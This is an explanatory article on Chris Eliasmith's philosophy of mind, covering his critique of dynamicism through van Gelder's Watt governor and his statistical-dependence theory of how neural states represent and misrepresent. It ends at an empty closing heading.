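# Chris Eliasmith's philosophy of mind: neural representation, dynamicism and computationalism

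## Eliasmith and the three theories of mind he set out to assess

Chris Eliasmith is a philosopher and theoretical neuroscientist at the University of Waterloo in Ontario, Canada. His philosophical work is about what kind of system a mind is and how a brain state can be about something outside the brain. From 1996 onwards he argued against two views of the mind. On the first, the mind is like a digital computer. On the second, it is a dynamical system, meaning that its behaviour follows equations of change over time, and it contains no representations. He later proposed his own theory, in which neurons do represent things and the mathematics of engineering helps to explain how.

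### Career and writings

Eliasmith took a first-class degree in systems design engineering in 1994 and a master's in philosophy in 1995, according to the University of Waterloo's staff profile, *Chris Eliasmith, PEng*. He then moved from Waterloo to the Philosophy-Neuroscience-Psychology Program at Washington University in St. Louis. In his doctoral dissertation, *How Neurons Mean*, Eliasmith (2000) especially thanks his advisor, the philosopher William Bechtel, and Charles H. Anderson, his mentor in computational neuroscience, the mathematical study of how nerve cells process information. The core of the committee also included the philosophers Andy Clark and Jesse Prinz. The title page, dated May 2000, already lists Eliasmith as an assistant professor at Waterloo. He now holds a joint post there in philosophy and systems design engineering and is the founding director of its Centre for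 Theoretical Neuroscience.

In the first chapter of his dissertation, Eliasmith argues that the brain is the sensible place to start in explaining the mind. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose best-known work defends the computer picture of the mind, had asked in print why everyone talks so much about the brain. Eliasmith replies that brains are "the only agreed upon instances of physical systems exhibiting mental function", so anyone who works out how they do it will have at least a partial theory of how a physical thing can have a mind, and that theory may cover more than brains. He concedes Fodor's logical point that this doesn't prove that mental states reduce to physical ones. He also complains that neuroscientists talk freely of cells representing things but rarely ask how a cell could misrepresent something.

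Eliasmith wrote his first papers in the area during his years in St. Louis. Eliasmith (1996), in *The third contender*, examined the claim that dynamical theories could replace the two established approaches to the mind. Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, focused on Tim van Gelder, the philosopher who led the dynamical movement. His 2000 dissertation presented a theory of what neural activity means. Eliasmith (2003), in *Moving Beyond Metaphors*, combined representation, computation and change over time in a single account. He returned to the theory of meaning in a 2005 article and a 2006 handbook chapter. Also in 2006, he and several colleagues published a reply to the proposal that the brain is a quantum computer.

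Alongside his philosophical work, Eliasmith worked with Anderson to develop a general method for building biologically detailed models of neural systems. He describes the method in his academic biography, *Chris Eliasmith*, and has applied it to rat navigation, working memory and lamprey swimming. He and Anderson published it in the 2003 book *Neural Engineering*, and the philosophical paper of that year draws on the same mathematics.

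### Three explanations of one memory

The three theories Eliasmith set out to assess disagree first of all about representation. A representation stands in for something else, as a pin on a map stands in for a town. On most theories of mind, a brain state can stand in for a cup on a table. Suppose a woman sees a cup at the left end of a table. The lights go out, and ten seconds later she reaches to the left and finds it. Each theory explains differently how she does this.

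**Symbolicism** is the classical view that thinking is manipulating symbols according to rules. On this view, when she sees the cup, she stores something like a sentence in memory, say AT(CUP, LEFT). When she wants a drink, a rule applies: if the goal is to get an object, and memory contains AT(object, place), reach towards that place. The rule operates on the form of the sentence, so it would work equally well for a shoe on the right. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave the view its standard statement in 1976, when they proposed that a system is intelligent because it is a physical symbol system of the right kind. In Fodor's version, the mind has a "language of thought", an inner code that expresses the rules it follows, much as a programming language does for a computer.

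The idealised computer behind this view is the Turing machine, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes a machine with a row of memory locations, usually pictured as squares on a tape, and a scanner that deals with one location at a time. The scanner is always in one of a limited number of internal states. For each combination of the current state and the symbol at the current location, a fixed table gives the operation to perform (such as writing a symbol or moving one square to the left) and the state to enter next. Such a machine could remember the cup by writing an L on a square and coming back to read it. Nothing needs to happen to the L in the meantime, and the theory of the machine is the same whether each step takes a microsecond or a year. Dynamicists object that the theory leaves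 out timing, since people have to think and act in real time.

Turing's machine also encouraged functionalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines this as the doctrine that what makes something a mental state of a particular type is the role it plays in its system, whatever its internal constitution. For a functionalist, the woman's memory is whatever state is caused by seeing the cup and, together with thirst, makes her reach left. A state of silicon chips with the same causes and effects would be the same memory, a claim philosophers call multiple realisability. Similarly, one program can run on computers that are built very differently. In *The Myth of the Turing Machine*, Eliasmith (2002) argues that the standard argument from Turing's work to multiple realisability contains a logical mistake.

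**Connectionism** is the view that thinking is best modelled by networks of simple connected units that learn from examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes the units as analogues of neurons, and the weights, which measure the strength of the connections between units, as models of the effects of synapses. To explain the woman's reach, a connectionist might propose fifty units, each of which responds most strongly to things at a certain point along the table. The units for the left end excite one another and inhibit the units for the right. The sight of the cup activates the left-hand units, which then keep one another active in the dark, and their connections to the arm direct the reach. The network starts with poor weights, and a learning procedure adjusts them a little after each mistake.

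Such a network still represents the cup's position, but as a pattern of activity over all fifty units rather than as a sentence. The pattern can be written as a list of fifty numbers, and the failure of one unit blurs the memory without erasing it. Connectionism revived in the early 1980s, when many researchers had come to see little reason for cognitive scientists to model the mind on the layout of a digital computer. According to Eliasmith, it succeeded where symbolicists had struggled, in recognising objects, generalising and learning, all of which depend on sensitivity to statistical structure.

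**Dynamicism** is the view that cognition should be described by equations of change over time, in its strong form without representation or computation. In the widest sense, a dynamical system is anything that changes through time, including connectionist networks and Turing machines. Van Gelder and his collaborator Robert Port therefore used the term more narrowly, for systems whose variables all change continuously and simultaneously, each affecting how the others change, according to differential equations.

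A few mathematical terms recur in Eliasmith's writings. A state variable is a quantity that describes a system's condition at a given moment, such as the angle of a pendulum. The state space is the set of all states the system could be in, with one dimension for each variable. A trajectory is the path the system takes through that space. Eliasmith defines an attractor as a point or path that the trajectory tends towards once it comes near.

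A toy equation shows how these notions could apply to the cup. Let the state variable x be the direction in which the woman's posture and gaze incline, negative for left and positive for right, and let it obey

dx/dt = x − x³ + u

where u is the pull of whatever she can see. In the dark u is zero, and x then has two attractors, −1 and +1. (It can also rest at 0, but the smallest nudge will send it away.) While she looks at the cup on the left, u is strongly negative, say −1, and this drives x below zero from wherever it was before. When the lights go out u returns to zero. The variable x settles at −1 and stays there, and ten seconds later she reaches left. She has consulted no sentence and applied no rule, and time is in the account from the start.

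The variable x could be seen as a representation, since its value seems to stand in for the cup while the cup is out of sight. Dynamicists answer that the equation explains the behaviour without mentioning representation, so a theory of mind need not mention it either. They also want models with few variables, even though the brain has billions of cells, and they count brain, body and environment as one system because each continuously influences the others.

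### The comparisons behind the theories

Eliasmith maintains that each of these theories grew out of a metaphor, which shaped its basic concepts as well as its popular explanations. Symbolicists think of the mind as a computer, or more exactly the software of the brain. Van Gelder compares it to the Watt governor, the spinning device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Connectionists compare the mind to the brain. Eliasmith counts this as a metaphor, even though connectionists believe that the mind really is the brain, because the units in their networks bear little resemblance to real neurons. The founders of the approach themselves spoke of "brain-style" processing and "abstract networks".

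He had been less harsh on connectionism seven years earlier. In *The third contender* he suggested that connectionism "may be the only viable solution to a unified cognitive theory", because a network can have representations and be a dynamical system at once. By 2003 he wanted to keep that combination but derive it from a theory of actual neurons.

Eliasmith argues for giving up the metaphors by comparing theories of mind to the history of theories of light. Isaac Newton thought of light as particles and Thomas Young thought of it as waves. Both theories suggested good experiments, but neither captured everything that light does. Eliasmith expects the same of theories of mind. Symbolicists were right to look for internal states, connectionists were right that statistics matter to representation, and dynamicists were right that symbolicism has no principled account of time. But physicists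 needed a new theory to get beyond waves and particles, whereas Eliasmith believes that the tools for understanding minds already exist and that engineers have used them for decades.

The tools he has in mind come largely from control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a goal, and he tells its history in parallel with that of psychology. Before the 1950s, behaviourists explained what people and animals do by relating inputs to outputs, and refused to speculate about anything in between. Classical control theory likewise described a machine only by how its output depended on its input. In the 1940s the cyberneticists applied that theory to living things. Then, in the mid-1950s, psychologists began to study what happens between input and output. Computers were the impressive machines of the day, and many psychologists took the mind to be one.

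Engineers opened their own black box at almost the same time. Modern control theory, which Eliasmith credits largely to a 1960 paper by Rudolf Kalman, added state variables to the description of a system. In its simplest form the description is

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

where x is the list of state variables and u is the input. The matrix A fixes how the present state affects the way the state changes, and B does the same for the input. If A is zero, x stays wherever the last input left it. Even this very simple system can therefore remember a position, and it can hold any position along the table, where the toy equation above allowed only left and right.

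Eliasmith thinks cognitive scientists overlooked all this because the computer metaphor was everywhere. The dates fit that explanation but don't prove it, and other things could have kept psychologists and control engineers apart. His point about the dynamicists is firmer. The Watt governor is a textbook example of a classical control system, so by choosing it as their model, they returned to the cyberneticists' tools and to limitations that engineers had since overcome.

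### The Dictionary of Philosophy of Mind

Eliasmith also founded the Dictionary of Philosophy of Mind, an online reference work. Dirhoo's *Philosophy of Mind*, an old web directory, lists it at a Washington University address, which suggests that he started it during his doctorate. It later had an address at Waterloo's philosophy department. The directory entry describes it as a dictionary of terms "commonly used, defined, contested, and misunderstood" in the philosophy of mind, open to submissions.

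Teachers and other reference writers referred readers to the dictionary. The lecturer who compiled Lancaster University's *Glossary* for students of knowledge, mind and language, last updated in March 2003, recommended it at the top of the page as "something larger and better". Entries in Kemerling's *A Dictionary of Philosophical Terms and Names* (1997) link to it, as well as to the Stanford and Internet encyclopedias of philosophy. On his personal page, *Chris Eliasmith*, last updated in November 2018, Eliasmith put the dictionary's traffic at about 100,000 hits a year.

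## The Watt governor and the case against dynamicism

### How the governor works

A steam engine speeds up when its load falls or its fire burns hotter, and slows down when the reverse happens. The machines it drives need a steady speed, so something has to keep adjusting the throttle valve, which controls the flow of steam. In the late eighteenth century James Watt used a spinning device, the centrifugal governor, to do this. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms hanging from it, each with a weight at the end. When the engine speeds up, the weights swing outwards and raise the arms. A linkage from the arms then narrows the valve, less steam gets through, and the engine slows. When the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

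Tim van Gelder built his 1995 article *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* around this device. He describes the motion of the arms with the equation

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

Here θ is the angle between the arms and the spindle, ω is the engine speed, and n is a gearing constant, so nω is the spindle speed. The arms have length l, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and r measures friction at the hinges. The first term on the right is the centrifugal effect, which pushes the weights outward, the second is the pull of gravity, and the third is friction, which damps the swinging.

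When the arms have settled at a steady angle away from the spindle, the left side and the friction term are both zero, and the equation reduces to

cos θ = g / (l(nω)²)

If the arms are 0.3 m long and the spindle turns at 7 radians per second (about 67 turns a minute), cos θ is 9.81/14.7, or 0.67, and the arms stand at about 48 degrees. At 8 radians per second they stand at about 59 degrees. Below about 5.7 radians per second they hang straight down.

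Suppose the engine is running at 7 when someone disconnects a loom. The load falls, so the spindle begins to speed up. If it reached 8 and stayed there, the arms would climb to 59 degrees, but they start closing the valve as soon as they rise. The engine settles slightly above 7, because a lighter load requires a narrower valve opening and therefore slightly higher arms. A second equation describes how the engine speed changes, which depends on the valve and therefore on θ. Each equation contains the other's variable, which dynamicists call coupling.

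### From the engine to the mind

Van Gelder compares Watt's governor with a computer doing the same job. The computer would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to move the valve, move it, and start again, using symbols for the quantities involved. The governor has no such steps or symbols. Its arm angle and the engine's speed affect each other continuously.

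Van Gelder defines a representation as something that stands in for a state of affairs and so enables a system to behave appropriately towards it. He denies that the governor's arm angle represents the engine's speed, mainly because the equations explain everything the governor does without the concept of representation. He adds that angle and speed correspond only at equilibrium, since the arms lag behind while the speed is changing. He then suggests that people, who also have to act in a world that changes while they act, may be more like the governor than like a Turing machine. If so, they need not compute or represent anything to behave intelligently.

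In his 1997 paper, Eliasmith accepts van Gelder's description of the governor but rejects the step from the governor to the mind, because nobody has shown that the two are alike in the relevant way. The philosopher William Bechtel thought van Gelder was also wrong about the governor itself. In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), Bechtel argued that the arm angle does represent the speed of the flywheel, because the valve responds to the angle and has no other access to the speed. Anthony Chemero replied in 2000 that one can describe the arms as representing the speed, but that the description adds nothing once one has the equations.

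Suppose rust jams the arms at 48 degrees while the spindle turns at 8 radians per second. Bechtel can say that the arms now misrepresent the speed. Chemero can say that r has become very large, which is enough to predict what the engine will do. Chemero seems to have the stronger position on the governor, but this settles little about brains, because nobody has a complete set of equations for them.

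Eliasmith asks what part the governor could play in a theory of mind. Van Gelder roughly equates it with the part the Turing machine plays for symbolicists. But a Turing machine is a mathematical object with unlimited memory that has been proved equivalent to the other members of its class, whereas the governor is a finite physical device, and no theorem specifies which other systems are "relevantly similar" to it. The governor also could not be a basic unit, like the connectionist's neuron, since nothing in biology suggests that brains consist of governors, and van Gelder himself rejects the idea. It can still be an example. Van Gelder uses it to argue that very different systems can do the same task, that cognitive tasks may not need symbol manipulation, and that cognitive systems may be dynamical, but connectionists had been arguing for all of this for years.

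Van Gelder partly answered the point about the Turing machine in 1998, when he restated his position and replied to more than two dozen pages of commentary. His new definition of a dynamical system did not refer to the governor. It counted a system as dynamical to the extent that its behaviour depends systematically on distances between its states, or on amounts of time. The engine's behaviour depends on how far the governor's arms have risen. On a Turing machine's tape, an L is no nearer to an M than to an R, and the machine responds only to which symbol is there. When critics objected that some measure of distance can always be contrived for a digital computer, van Gelder added that the measure must not itself depend on how the system behaves.

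In 2003 Eliasmith described the limits of classical control theory, to which the governor belongs. Its methods handled one variable at a time, relied on graphs and rules of thumb, and could not include noise. He thinks these limits are too severe for anything as complex as a brain. This is a good reason not to expect the brain to work like a large governor, but it isn't an objection to van Gelder's mathematics. Van Gelder's equation describes the angle of the arms and its rate of change, which are internal states of the device, and the dynamical systems theory he recommends can deal with many variables at once.

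### What dynamicists are committed to

The earlier paper, from 1996, is about dynamicism as a whole. In it, Eliasmith takes dynamicism to require that a model of cognition be embedded in its environment, low-dimensional, complex, described by coupled differential equations, and non-representational. He finds a difficulty with each requirement.

Eliasmith argues against embeddedness by considering what a complete model of brain, body and environment would contain. He estimates that a human brain has about a trillion connections, and the environment adds the weather, ocean currents and billions of other brains. Nobody could measure the starting value of every variable. Even with unlimited computing power, the result would be a path through a space of at least a trillion dimensions that nobody could interpret. Van Gelder's 1998 article contains a sensible reply, that investigators always choose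 which variables to study, though whether those variables form a system depends on nature. Astronomers leave most of the universe out of their models of the solar system. Eliasmith's objection works only against someone who thinks that a model must include everything.

Dynamicists want low-dimensional models partly because equations with few variables are easier to analyse. To reduce billions of cells to a handful of variables, they use collective parameters, each of which stands for the combined behaviour of many parts. Eliasmith argues that it is hard to say what such a parameter means. Connectionists can trace behaviour back to units and symbolicists can trace it to symbols, but a collective parameter hides the mechanism. Using van Gelder's own example, he argued in 2003 that anyone can measure the arm angle of a governor, but it is "not at all clear" how to measure the "motivation" of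 a brain.

Some collective parameters are easy to measure, though. Van Gelder's favourite case in 1998 was Scott Kelso's work on people wagging their two index fingers. At low speeds people can keep their fingers either in phase or in antiphase, half a cycle apart. As they speed up, the antiphase pattern breaks down and they switch to moving in phase. Kelso, with Hermann Haken and Herbert Bunz, described this with one variable, the relative phase φ:

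dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

The in-phase pattern (φ = 0) is an attractor whenever a and b are positive. The antiphase pattern (φ = 180 degrees) is an attractor only while b/a is greater than 1/4, and the model assumes that this ratio falls as the fingers speed up. A camera can measure φ, so Eliasmith's complaint about meaning doesn't apply. His complaint about mechanism does, because the equation doesn't specify which nerve cells produce the switch. A reviewer had already pointed out to him that some dynamicists derive their collective variables from lower-level behaviour. He concedes this in a note but answers that many do not.

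Dynamicists see the complexity of their models as a strength, since people behave in complex and sometimes chaotic ways. Eliasmith worries that this argument can rest on the vocabulary of chaos rather than its mathematics. He cites clinical psychologists who equated chaos with overwhelming anxiety, creativity and destructiveness, though no one had measured any of these in the way the mathematics requires. He also criticises a much more careful model, Christine Skarda and Walter Freeman's 1987 account of smell in rabbits, in which electrical activity in the olfactory bulb is chaotic at rest and becomes more orderly when the animal recognises a scent. The model's output was statistically indistinguishable from recordings of resting animals. Eliasmith objects that chaotic systems magnify small differences, so a slightly inaccurate model soon diverges from the real brain. This rules out long-range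 prediction of the exact signal, but the model can still be tested on its statistics, as Skarda and Freeman did.

His only objection to the coupled differential equations is that they aren't new. Paul Smolensky had described connectionist networks in 1988 as systems of exactly this kind, with one state variable for each unit. Skarda and Freeman themselves said that their model supported connectionist research. Eliasmith concludes that dynamicism is either a style of connectionism or, where it differs, mistaken. This goes too far, since the finger-wagging model is a good one and contains no network. But the objection is a serious difficulty for anyone who claims to depart radically from existing theories, as Esther Thelen and Linda Smith did in 1994.

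### A model of hunger

Van Gelder used the Motivational Oscillatory Theory to show that his approach could handle thinking. James Townsend developed this framework in 1992, and it is closely related to his work with Jerome Busemeyer on decision making. Its differential equations describe motivation, preference, consumption and movement towards an object of desire. Van Gelder introduced it with the example of someone choosing between several options, each with attractions and drawbacks, and said this was a high-level cognitive task if anything is.

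Eliasmith points out that the model is about deciding to eat. Every animal gets hungry repeatedly, and a model of that cycle explains little about how a person makes a difficult decision. The theory also doesn't fit van Gelder's description of dynamicism. Busemeyer and Townsend write that its computations "are assumed to be realized by an underlying neural system", whereas van Gelder wanted an example of cognition without computation.

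In the 1996 paper, Eliasmith had also reviewed Townsend's own account of the model's problems. Townsend wrote that psychologists often have little idea which values to assign to the parameters, and that even this simple system was not fully understood. According to Eliasmith, the model needs a new description for each task, and its user has to intervene when it goes wrong. If the parameter values have to change with every task, a good fit may show only that someone chose them well.

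By 1998 van Gelder was using a better example, Busemeyer and Townsend's decision field theory. When a person weighs up two risky options, the anticipated value of each, which the theory calls its valence, fluctuates as attention moves between possible gains and losses. The valences add up over time into a preference, and the person chooses when a preference crosses a threshold. Busemeyer and Townsend claimed that this predicted people's choices better than models without time or chance. The theory also predicts how long the choices take. It isn't limited to eating, which answers one complaint about the earlier model. Eliasmith replied that nobody knows how to measure valence, whereas the velocity of a planet can be measured. But psychologists often infer a hidden quantity from behaviour, and this is reasonable if the same values then predict new behaviour. The objection therefore has to be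 judged model by model. It counts heavily against Townsend's model of eating, given what Townsend says about it, and much less against decision field theory.

### Continuity and noise

Dynamicists also used the brain's continuity to argue against computation. An arm has a position at every instant, and van Gelder and Robert Port said that cognitive processes likewise have a state at every instant. A digital computer moves between separate states and stores numbers with limited precision, so it seems that no digital description could capture what a brain does.

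Eliasmith (2001), in *Attractive and In-Discrete*, replies that everything physical is continuous in this sense, including digital computers, so dynamicists need to show that continuity matters to cognition in particular. Suppose the time between two spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send, carries a message. If the exact interval mattered, each interval would carry an infinite amount of information, because writing down an arbitrary real number takes infinitely many digits. But neurons are noisy. Synapses sometimes fail to release their chemical signal, the amount they release varies, and the fibres that carry spikes shift their timing slightly. The measurements Eliasmith cites put the information at about 3 to 7 bits per spike, enough to distinguish 8 to 128 possibilities. He concludes that the brain's information processing can be described equally well as continuous and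 noisy or as discrete.

This defeats the argument from continuity, and Eliasmith notes that the connectionist Paul Churchland had made the same mistake. But it does not refute van Gelder's later position. Eliasmith had already raised the point in a commentary on the 1998 article, and van Gelder answered that his definition required quantities, not continuity. Eight distinguishable intervals still range from short to long, and a neuron's response can still depend on the interval's length.

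The other half of the 2001 paper is about concepts, which some dynamicists had suggested are attractors. Eliasmith borrows an objection from the mathematician David Mumford: a system cannot settle partly into one attractor and partly into another, so concepts become all-or-nothing, just as they are for the symbolicist. He adds that typical dynamicist models have between three and eight dimensions, whereas an average adult knows well over 15,000 words and can combine them into far more concepts. A system with few dimensions generally has fewer and simpler attractors, although the one-variable equation dx/dt = sin x has infinitely many. But those attractors lie in a row, each with two neighbours, whereas a concept such as "dog" resembles many others in many respects. The argument is persuasive against models with few variables, but van Gelder said in 1998 that he did not require few variables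 and counted many large connectionist networks as dynamical models.

### Dynamicists with representations

Eliasmith objects mainly to the rejection of representation. Behaviourists had also tried to explain behaviour without it, and he thinks their failure should have been a warning. People seem to turn objects round in their heads and examine them, and they use words and pictures all day. He grants that representation may be the wrong idea for some habits and movements. He also grants that robots without it can behave impressively, but he doubts that their insect-like reactions will scale up to what mammals do. The comparison with behaviourism is a little unfair, because behaviourists avoided internal states and dynamicists write equations for them. But the view he attacks did have defenders, including Thelen and Smith, who wrote of their own theory, "We are not building representations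 at all!"

Van Gelder's position was less clear. In the 1995 article he said that representation and computation belong to a cluster of properties that normally occur together, and that the governor has none of them. Later in the same article he allowed that dynamical models could contain representations, which might be attractors, trajectories or something more exotic. Eliasmith sees a contradiction, and he asks why the governor's arms would not count as representations on such a broad view. Van Gelder never gave a good answer. In a 1998 reply to critics, he said that most dynamical models use representations and that he had never denied that representations exist. Daniel Dennett complained that there seemed to be two van Gelders, one who wanted to abolish representations and another who only wanted better ones. Dennett thought the second was right but not revolutionary.

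The philosopher Carlos Zednik has since argued that many dynamicists accept representations, and Gregor Schöner's later work is a good example. Schöner had worked with Kelso on the coordination of movement, and then developed models he calls dynamic neural fields. A field gives a level of activation to every value of some quantity, such as every direction in which an arm could reach. Nearby directions excite one another and distant ones inhibit one another. A strong enough input produces a peak of activation, which can outlast the input. The position of the peak represents a direction. Schöner and his colleagues have constructed such activation profiles from the firing of neurons in monkeys' motor cortex.

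These models are fully dynamical, but they have representations, many dimensions, and variables that researchers can estimate from recordings, so most of Eliasmith's objections to dynamicism don't apply to them. His claim that dynamicists have no new paradigm still applies, because a field of this kind closely resembles a connectionist network whose units excite their neighbours.

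## What a neuron's firing is about

When researchers reconstruct the direction of a reach from the firing of neurons in a monkey's motor cortex, they show that the firing carries information about direction, but not that it means anything to the monkey. A doctor can tell from a child's spots that the child has measles, but if the spots turn out to come from an allergy, only the doctor has made a mistake. Brains, unlike spots, do make mistakes, as when a woman sees a cat at dusk and takes it for a dog.

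In his dissertation, Eliasmith asks how neural states get the kind of meaning that can be mistaken, which he calls the problem of neurosemantics. He separates the vehicle, the referent and the content. In the woman's case, the vehicle is a group of firing neurons, the referent is the cat in front of her, and the content is the set of properties that the firing ascribes to the cat, here those of a dog.

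### The theories he hoped to replace

On a causal theory, a mental state is about whatever causes it. Dogs cause a woman's "dog" state, but so does a cat seen at dusk. The state therefore seems to be about dogs-or-cats, which would mean she isn't mistaken when she takes the cat for a dog. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Jerry Fodor answered that cats can trigger the state only because dogs do, and not the other way round. Eliasmith objects that this restates the problem, because Fodor doesn't say what makes one connection depend on the other.

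Fred Dretske answered that the state has the function of indicating dogs, a function it acquired through evolution or learning. It follows that an exact duplicate of the woman with no past would have no thoughts about dogs. Eliasmith finds this hard to accept, and he offers the more realistic case of a network with randomly generated weights that happen to match those of a trained network. The two would behave identically, and he thinks nobody would attribute meanings to only one of them.

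Conceptual role theorists hold that the meaning of "dog" lies in the inferences people draw with it, for instance that the thing is furry and has four legs. This explains how "the morning star" and "the evening star" can differ in meaning although both refer to Venus. But the theory doesn't connect meaning to the world, so it can't explain why calling a cat a dog is false. Two-factor theorists say that meaning depends on both causes and inferences. Fodor and Ernest Lepore asked what keeps the two factors aligned, and why no sentence has the inferential role of "4 is a prime number" and the truth conditions of "water is wet". Eliasmith tries to derive both factors from a single process, the computations that neurons perform.

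### Encoding, decoding and transformation

Take the cup on the table again, and let x be its position, from −1 at the left end to +1 at the right. Suppose one neuron fires 50 + 50x spikes per second and another fires 50 − 50x. This is the encoding. With the cup at 0.4, the neurons fire at 70 and 30. To decode the position, multiply each rate by a fixed weight and add the results:

estimate of x = 0.01 × 70 − 0.01 × 30 = 0.4

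This decoding is linear because it only multiplies each firing rate by a weight and adds the results. Real neurons are noisy. If the first neuron fired at 74, for example, the estimate would be 0.44. Such errors largely cancel when there are many neurons. Theorists choose the weights that minimize the average squared error over the whole range of x, given the noise.

Linear decoding also works on individual spikes. Eliasmith describes a 1992 experiment in which Warland and colleagues moved a single wind-sensitive hair on a cricket and recorded from the neuron attached to it. To recover the movement, they replaced each recorded spike with a copy of one fixed curve and added up the copies. The sum followed the movement closely, and the spikes carried about 300 bits per second.

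A transformation uses different weights to extract a function of x. Weights of 0.02 and −0.02 would give 2x. The two neurons above could not give x², because a weighted sum of straight lines is always a straight line. But a larger population whose neurons start firing at different values of x can approximate the curve.

In Eliasmith's equations, the strength of the connection between two neurons is the sender's decoding weight multiplied by the receiver's sensitivity to x. The receiver turns incoming spikes into outgoing ones, and x appears only in the theorist's description, so the theory doesn't require a neuron to work out the value of x. Decoding weights therefore differ from connectionist weights, which belong to the connections themselves.

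Other neurons can extract position (x), 2x and x² from the same population, so a theory of representation has to say which of these the population represents. In *Neurosemantics and Categories*, Eliasmith (2005) argues that it represents the variable from which all the other decoded quantities follow. Position determines position squared, but a squared position of 9 could come from 3 degrees to the right or 3 to the left, so position squared doesn't determine position. This rule can't decide every case, since position and position cubed each determine the other. Eliasmith then appeals to the rest of science, in which position is a standard category and its powers are not. Unlike the first rule, which depends only on what the neurons do, this appeal depends on how scientists describe the world.

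### The blowfly and the animal's perspective

The blowfly has neurons called H1, about four synapses in from the light receptors of the eye, that are sensitive to motion across its field of view. Robert de Ruyter van Steveninck and William Bialek tethered a fly and recorded from an H1 neuron for long enough to estimate how often each velocity occurred together with each number of spikes. Eliasmith relies on two graphs drawn from these data. For the first, the researchers took all the moments with a given number of spikes and averaged the velocity, which gave a nearly straight line. For the second, they took all the moments with a given velocity and averaged the number of spikes, which gave an S-shaped curve. Bayes' rule connects the two:

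P(velocity | spikes) × P(spikes) = P(spikes | velocity) × P(velocity)

Most neuroscientists work in the second way, presenting a known stimulus and recording the response. Eliasmith advises them to take "the animal's perspective" as well. He means that theorists should limit themselves to the information the animal has, and he is not making a claim about consciousness. The fly has no independent access to the velocity and has to work it out from spikes.

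The change of direction affects what a scientist will say a cell represents. Suppose an experimenter shows a monkey a face turned 20 degrees and finds a cell that responds. If she starts from the stimulus, she will say the cell represents that face at that angle. If she starts from the spikes, she will say the cell represents that there is a face at about 20 degrees, which is a hypothesis about the world and could be false.

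The straight line is weaker support for this advice than Eliasmith suggests. Whether the graph is straight depends partly on how often each velocity occurred during the recording, and he warns elsewhere that a poor choice of stimuli distorts such estimates. Nor does the convenience of a straight line for researchers show that the fly's brain uses it. The point about access is stronger because it doesn't depend on the shape of the graphs.

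### The statistical dependence hypothesis

Dretske had also started from the response. In 1981 he required that a signal make its source certain, so the probability of a dog, given the "dog" response, had to be one. Eliasmith objects that no probability measured in a real brain is one. His statistical dependence hypothesis is instead that neural responses are about the causally related events on which they depend most strongly across all stimulus conditions. An H1 neuron's responses, for example, are about horizontal velocity. In a second version, the referent of a response on a single occasion is the causally related event on which it depends most strongly in the conditions at the time.

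High dependence between a neural state and something else isn't enough to make that thing the state's referent. Two people looking at the same cat may have neural states that match each other more closely than either matches the cat. Eliasmith rules out the other person's neural state as the referent by requiring a transfer of energy between vehicle and referent, an idea he takes from David Fair's theory of causation. Light carries energy from the cat to each brain, and nothing comparable passes between the brains. The energy may also flow outwards, so neurons that control the eye muscles can have the eye's position as their referent.

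Eliasmith needs one more condition, because a neuron usually depends most strongly on the neurons next to it. When someone reaches for a pen, for example, part of the brain predicts the signals that the arm will shortly send back. The prediction matches those signals better than it matches the arm, but Eliasmith wants to say that it is about the arm's position. He therefore rules out any referent whose dependence with the vehicle can be explained by a computational description of the link between them. Neurons compute the prediction and process the returning signals, so this condition rules out the signals and leaves the arm as the referent.

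The referent is only part of the meaning. A neural state might occur whenever something blue is in view, even though the rest of the brain never uses it. An outside observer could use that state to detect blue, but Eliasmith thinks it would be odd to say that it means blue to the animal. Content therefore also depends on the transformations a vehicle takes part in, and the most common of these supply something like its core meaning. He believes he has answered Fodor and Lepore's question about what keeps the two factors, the link to the world and the later use, together, because the same mathematics of encoding and decoding describes both.

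No two people use their neurons in exactly the same way, so on this theory no two people mean exactly the same thing by "dog". Eliasmith accepts this and compares meanings to noses, which count as the same body part although their shapes differ. In *A Dynamic Account of the Structure of Concepts*, a master's thesis that Eliasmith supervised, Blouw (2011) likewise argues that people share a concept if their versions of it are similar enough. This leaves open how similar is enough, but a theory that required identical meanings would have trouble explaining why people so often only partly understand one another.

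### How a fly or a bird can be wrong

Stationary lights that flash one after another can look like a single moving light, as on a cinema marquee. Suppose a blowfly sees such flashes and its H1 neuron fires. On this occasion the firing depends most strongly on the flashes, so they are its referent. Across all conditions the firing depends most strongly on velocity, so its content is that something is moving at a certain speed. Nothing is moving, so the fly has misrepresented the flashes. The woman at dusk makes the same kind of error, because the firing of her "dog" neurons depends most strongly on dogs across all conditions but on a cat this time.

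Errors of this kind come in degrees. Someone who has just seen a black dog will name its colour correctly, but if she is asked to pick the exact shade from a series of samples, she will eventually choose the wrong one. Eliasmith concludes that representations are better or worse, and that they can be divided into right and wrong only at a stated level of precision.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan raised a difficulty for any theory based on statistics. A nervous animal may be wrong far more often than right, because a false alarm does it little harm, while a missed predator can kill it. Eliasmith replies with the example of a bird that has a "cat" response. Suppose cats make up 1% of what the bird encounters, and the response fires at 90% of cats and at 60% of everything else. In 10,000 encounters, the response fires at 90 of the 100 cats and at 5,940 of the 9,900 other things. Only 90 of the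 6,030 firings, about 1.5%, are correct.

Eliasmith measures dependence by dividing the probability of firing at a given kind of thing by the overall probability of firing, which is 0.603:

cats: 0.90 / 0.603 = 1.49

non-cats: 0.60 / 0.603 = 0.995

The firing depends more strongly on cats, even though non-cats cause nearly all of it. This holds whenever a cat is more likely than a non-cat to trigger firing, however rare cats are. (One line of Eliasmith's appendix mislabels the second quantity, but the formulas beneath it compare the right pair.) This result is a good answer to Millikan and shows why a theory of content shouldn't simply count causes.

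### Which measure of dependence

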